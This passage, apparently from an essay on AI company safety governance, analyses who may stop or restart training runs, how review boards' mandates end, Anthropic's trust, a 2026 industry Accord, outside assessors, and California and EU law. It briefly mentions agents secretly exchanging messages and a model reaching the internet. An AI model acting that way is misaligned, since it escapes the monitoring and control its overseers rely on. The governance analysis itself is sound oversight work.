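The September incident supports part of each side's case. The automatic stop failed and the human backup took hours, the kind of thin protection Robinson described. But OpenAI then gave up 11 days of work on its most capable models and held back a new one, so it was evidently willing to give up some progress for safety. Its reply deals mainly with better equipment, whereas Robinson's complaint was about pace and planning. OpenAI's promise not to outrun its own safeguards comes closest to addressing that complaint, but the company would still judge for itself when its models have become too capable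 to manage.

### What a 90-day board could realistically control

At OpenAI, the need to stop a run became urgent within minutes or hours, but the pauses that followed lasted for days or weeks. A temporary board is too slow to decide on a stop but has time to decide on a restart. A premature restart can also repeat the original danger, whereas an unnecessary stop usually wastes some hours of computing. Staff should therefore be able to stop a run easily but need another body's agreement to restart it.

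| Decision | Time usually available | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run or an agent | Minutes | Staff on duty, or software under their control |
| Suspend employees' use of a model | Minutes to hours | Staff on duty |
| Withdraw a released model | Minutes to days | Permanent managers, with immediate notice to the board |
| Restart after a serious safety stop | Days to weeks | The temporary board, if it is a committee of directors |
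| Release a new model | Weeks | The temporary board, if it is a committee of directors |

The board can also influence urgent decisions without making them. At the start of its term, it can approve the list of triggers and the names of the people on duty. It can require a report within 24 hours of every serious stop, and of every serious alert after which staff decided to continue. It can then test these arrangements with an unannounced drill, in which staff must stop a harmless job while someone outside the team records how long they take. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned the management of safety drills to one of the company's own teams. A single drill would have a good chance of exposing the kind of confusion that delayed the September stop.

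A board could reasonably keep the power to order a stop itself for dangers that build up slowly. If OpenAI's agents had been secretly exchanging messages for weeks and staff could not explain why, a committee could have considered the evidence and suspended the tests without having to act within the hour. The charter would have to say explicitly that this power covers training and internal use.

Permanent staff should remain responsible for running the monitoring systems, covering night shifts and operating the shutdown controls. These jobs take practice, and newcomers would spend much of a 90-day term learning them. The company will also still need someone to do them after the term ends. A temporary board is particularly ill-suited to overseeing released models, because customers may discover a serious fault months after its members have left.

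Suppose a model in training at Larkfield AI, the invented company with a 90-day committee, reaches the internet at two in the morning on day 80. The engineer on duty has 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, can't, and stops the run without calling a manager. By noon, the three directors on the committee receive a report and a second team's proof that the model has stopped. They refuse to allow a restart until engineers have closed the gap and outside testers have checked the repair. If the testers need until day 95, the run stays off and the directors' audit committee, which has no end date, decides whether to restart it.

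## Who can extend, change or end the board's authority?

Larkfield's committee can pass its unfinished work to the audit committee because the directors arranged this in advance. Without such an arrangement, the company usually decides whether to let a review board expire at the end of its first mandate, renew it, convert it into a standing committee, move its work into a management team, or dissolve it early.

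### Five ways a mandate can end

| Ending | Who has to act | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody | The Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, which ended with its findings |
| Renewal | The company, and members who are willing to stay | DeepMind Health's reviewers, who began with one-year terms and went on to a second annual report |
| Conversion | The directors | Boeing's temporary committee, which led to the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee |
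| Absorption by management | Managers | None confirmed; OpenAI disputes a report about its Preparedness team |
| Early dissolution | Whoever created the body | Google's council, nine days after its announcement |

OpenAI's SSC is missing from the table because only its first task had a deadline.

Renewal gives the company and the board a chance to bargain, as DeepMind and its reviewers did over pay and publication in 2018. But a board whose term is about to end bargains from a weak position, because the company can let the term expire.

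Absorption is the hardest ending for outsiders to notice, because the same people may keep doing the same work under different managers. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain. Both accounts could be partly true if the specialists kept their tasks but no longer worked as one unit. Preparedness was always a management team, not an independent review board, but a board could disappear in the same way. A charter can guard against this by requiring the company to name publicly who will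 hold each of the board's powers after any reorganisation.

### Why the creator can usually end it

Directors can dissolve a committee by resolution, just as they created it, and a chief executive can withdraw a management charter even more easily. The ways to make either step harder differ mainly in whose agreement the company needs.

The simplest protection against early dissolution of a review board is a higher voting threshold. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision, so a company with nine directors could require seven votes to dissolve its review board early. The same threshold has to apply to changing that bylaw, or five directors could repeal the bylaw and then dissolve the review board.

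A term in the certificate of incorporation is stronger because the directors normally need a shareholder vote to change it. The certificate is also a public filing, so outsiders can read the term and notice an amendment. The protection the vote gives depends on who holds the shares. Founders with a majority may be able to approve the change themselves, and they may also be the executives whom the review board is supposed to check.

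A contract requires the other party's consent to any change, and an outside evaluator can sue if the company breaks it. But a court may award money instead of ordering the company to let the evaluator back in. A company can also honor a short contract until it ends and then decline to sign another, so contracts are better at preventing early dissolution than at securing renewal.

Agreements with a public authority involve a party that does not depend on the company. OpenAI can't unilaterally end its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, but the two sides can agree to change it. A commentator in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. An attorney general who agreed would probably have to explain the decision publicly, which is a real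 obstacle, but a later attorney general may care less about the Safety and Security Committee than the one who signed.

The weakest protection is a duty to give notice, which doesn't prevent a change. Its value depends on what the recipient can do in the time available. California's attorney general can go to court, for example, whereas employees who read about a change on the company's website can only object or leave. Notice before a change is much more useful than notice afterwards, because it is easier to talk directors out of a change than to get them to reverse it.

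For a 90-day board, a voting threshold in the bylaws and a promise of advance public notice would be quick to set up. They would deal with the most likely problem, which is that a few impatient executives persuade the directors to end the review just before an unwelcome report.

### Should the mandate have a sunset clause?

A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Its main advantage is that the company has to reconsider the body. Nobody has a reason to put a standing committee's future on the agenda, so it can last for years after its members have stopped asking hard questions, or collect new duties until it has no time for the original one. Directors may also accept a stronger power if it is temporary. Directors who would never give a committee a permanent veto over releases might agree to a veto over a single model's release.

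If a board's refusals lapse when its term ends, the company can wait instead of complying. Suppose a board with a 90-day term refuses a release until engineers make a repair that takes 30 days. If it refuses on day 20, making the repair is quicker than waiting the remaining 70 days. From day 60 onwards, waiting takes no longer than the repair and requires less work. The board therefore has real power over this fault for only the first 60 days of its term, or the first 30 if the repair takes 60 days. A sunset clause does the most harm when a fault takes a long time to repair, and such faults are often the serious ones.

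Larkfield's charter avoids this because its holds stay in force after the committee ends. The holds protect against faults the committee has found, but not against those it would have found a month later. Whether anyone looks for those later faults depends on whether the board continues. If the term ends unless the directors renew it, a busy or reluctant company can end the board by letting the date pass. A charter can reverse this default by renewing the term once, for another 90 days, unless the directors vote against renewal and publish their reasons.

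Another option is to extend the term only while serious findings remain open. This ties extensions to need, but lets members stay in office by refusing to close a finding. The charter would have to cap the number of extensions and let another body, such as the audit committee, judge whether a finding is serious.

The date of the renewal vote affects the review board's behaviour. If the directors vote after the final report, they know how useful the board was, but members who want to stay have a reason to soften their conclusions. An earlier vote gives the directors less information but prevents them from denying renewal because of the report's conclusions. The earlier vote seems better for a safety board, since an unnecessary extension wastes some money, while a softened report could hide the fault that the company hired the board to find.

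### Authority that grows: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more authority over time, which is the opposite of a sunset clause. The Trust is permanent, and it chooses directors instead of reviewing models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's directors picked the first five after a year-long search, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees elect new ones "in consultation with the company", according to Anthropic's announcement of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's appointment.

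The trust's power comes from Class T shares, a special class that Anthropic created in 2023, which carry the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original plan described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect this majority within four years. The company must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the business.

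Anthropic gave two reasons for phasing the power in. The structure was an experiment, and a gradual start left time to correct mistakes. The company also believed that a young business works best when few people have a say, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow. A cautious company might accept a safety board on similar terms, such as letting it comment on the first release and stop the third. But the board could not stop the early releases, and a young company can produce a dangerous model.

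Under the certificate of incorporation, the last step in the schedule would take effect on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the directors determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024, but it did not announce a majority until April 2026. The directors may have made their determination late, the certificate may define the funds raised more narrowly, or the trust may have been slow to use a right it already had. In any case, the clause let the directors decide when the eight months began. If a charter ties new powers to a milestone, someone outside the company should be able to declare that it has been reached.

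#### How many directors does the trust choose?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board. According to Kingston, a business ethics professor, Anthropic said that with his appointment, directors chosen by the trust "now make up a majority of the Board". Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

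Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public supports that caution. The filing provides for seven directors, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust elects three and other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. So if the trust lost confidence in the company's leadership, it could replace only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

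Even with a majority, the trust would act slowly and indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The filing, as reported, doesn't give it a vote on releases either. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with a decision "will have to go through the effort of removing directors". Removing directors can change a company's direction over months, but is too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

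#### Who can change the trust?

Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be agreed between the trustees and either the directors or the other shareholders. Under what it calls a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

The main criticism of the trust concerns this failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything they dislike. The details are hard to check because Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement as of July 2026, according to Yoshino and Lemos. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the version of the certificate from before the planned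 share sale. That version gave shareholders more than one route, one of which required 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. AI Lab Watch found the text hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public description and suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the unpublished agreement.

Anthropic replies that a new structure is rarely right at the first attempt and so needs a way to be corrected, and that a high and rising threshold protects the trust from casual changes. This is partly persuasive. Trustees who elect their own successors could become incompetent or obstructive, and it is risky to have a body that nobody can correct. A threshold of 85% is also hard to reach if the shareholders disagree. But neither point explains why people with a financial interest in the company should be the ones who can override the trustees. An attorney general or a court could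 hold the same emergency power without that conflict of interest.

The share sale moves this power towards the people who run Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. Employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is now less vulnerable to outside investors but more vulnerable to Amodei and his colleagues. They may care more about safety than investors do, but they are also the managers whose decisions the trust exists to check.

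The founders' power will eventually end, because the Class F share will expire, along with the employees' special shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and the share has expired, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and thinks the change may come too late to affect the most important decisions about AI. A review board could face a similar problem if its full powers took effect only after the releases that most needed review.

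### The Accord and its deadlines

A company may also keep or create a review body because outsiders expect it to. The most prominent example is the Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer is an independent committee of directors that oversees the other three.

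President Trump called the voluntary Accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also does not specify how the committee should operate, what it must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, who counts as an independent auditor, or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could therefore keep its promise with a committee that only reads reports and sends reminders. It could also dissolve the committee after a year, which would be embarrassing but would not break any law.

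Reuters reported that officials and the companies met on 3 December 2026 to set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines, like the SSC's 90 days, are for first tasks.

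The dates leave little time for a real review. An auditor who starts on 31 December has a month before the committee's deadline, and the minimum standards for judging the company may not exist until the same day. The first meetings can settle what the auditors will examine and how they will report, but are unlikely to establish whether the controls work. The second and third meetings, which have no set dates, will be more informative.

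OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about a suitable committee. OpenAI already has the SSC, although it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's. Anthropic's filing names a safety and risk committee of its own board. The Standard lists the committee's members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, neither of whom works for Anthropic. If they disagree, the committee can't reach a majority unless its rules provide a way to break the tie.

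As of 5 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, do not appear to have named the members of an Accord committee or defined its powers. They have until the end of January, so this doesn't suggest they will miss the deadline. They could give the job to an existing audit or risk committee. That would be quick, but directors who already supervise accounts, privacy and lawsuits may have little time for model safety.

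The government could go further by turning the Accord's steps into law, a possibility raised in its text. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. The leaders of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the signing but did not sign the Accord.

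### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors can keep pressure on the company between committee meetings if it gives them enough access. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, but its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments mainly as tests of the company's claims about its frontier models' abilities and safeguards. An embedded assessor could also watch how the company itself works.

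When OpenAI named its four assessors in November, critics argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

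OpenAI's Lama Ahmad answered that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It will let the assessors publish their findings after it removes confidential information.

The assessors will see internal models and training processes that outsiders rarely see, and the company has good reasons to protect trade secrets and its employees' private conversations. But the assessors most need to meet employees who have noticed something alarming, and those employees may not want the company to know about the conversation. Informal messages also show what staff worried about before any official report. The published terms give the assessors good access to the technology but much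 weaker access to staff. This is less access than an ordinary employee has, so the critics are right about the promise, even if the programme improves on earlier testing.

OpenAI also controls whether the access grows. Around the time of the announcement, three dismissed employees who had worked on safety at OpenAI said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak may have reasons to judge his former employer harshly, but his job there points to a practical weakness. Outside assessors depend on a few helpful employees, whom the company can reassign or dismiss without changing the assessors' contract.

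A contract with assessors should list their minimum access and let them report any reduction to a committee of directors. It should also specify who decides on an extension. Apollo's four months will end whether or not it has answered its question. If OpenAI alone decides whether to continue, Apollo will have a financial reason to be agreeable in its second report.

### What California and the European Union require

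A law, unlike a voluntary accord, can require a company to keep a safety body whether or not its managers want one. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, does not require one. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes, and how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

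SB 53 lets developers choose their own governance practices. A review board would qualify, and a single executive with a clear duty might too. Large developers must also let employees report certain dangers anonymously, and must share those reports at least every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

SB 53 matters more for a board that already exists. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework gives a review board a part in release decisions, bypassing the board could break the law. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the SSC, so removing the committee from it would presumably count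 as a material change. The public might still learn of such a change only after the next launch. A $1 million penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the duty to explain the change in public is probably the stronger restraint.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking whether it is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

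A signatory is presumed to meet the code's oversight requirement if it assigns oversight to a specific committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body, such as a council. Smaller companies may assign it to one board member. A review board is therefore a recognised way to comply, but the code does not require one, nor does it require that the overseer be able to stop a release. Signatories describe the division of responsibilities in a framework and must send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming them. The office would therefore learn that a committee had been abolished much sooner than a regulator would under California's 30-day rule, though again only after the decision.

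Neither text would stop a company from letting a temporary board expire, as long as someone else took over its responsibilities. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) goes further and proposes amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. It studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concludes that the structures these companies designed for themselves created new conflicts. Under such a law, directors could still replace the committee's members or give it little to do, but they could not abolish it. The requirement would suit a standing committee better than a 90-day board, because the legal duty to have a committee would have no end date. A temporary board could then do the intensive work and report to the standing committee.
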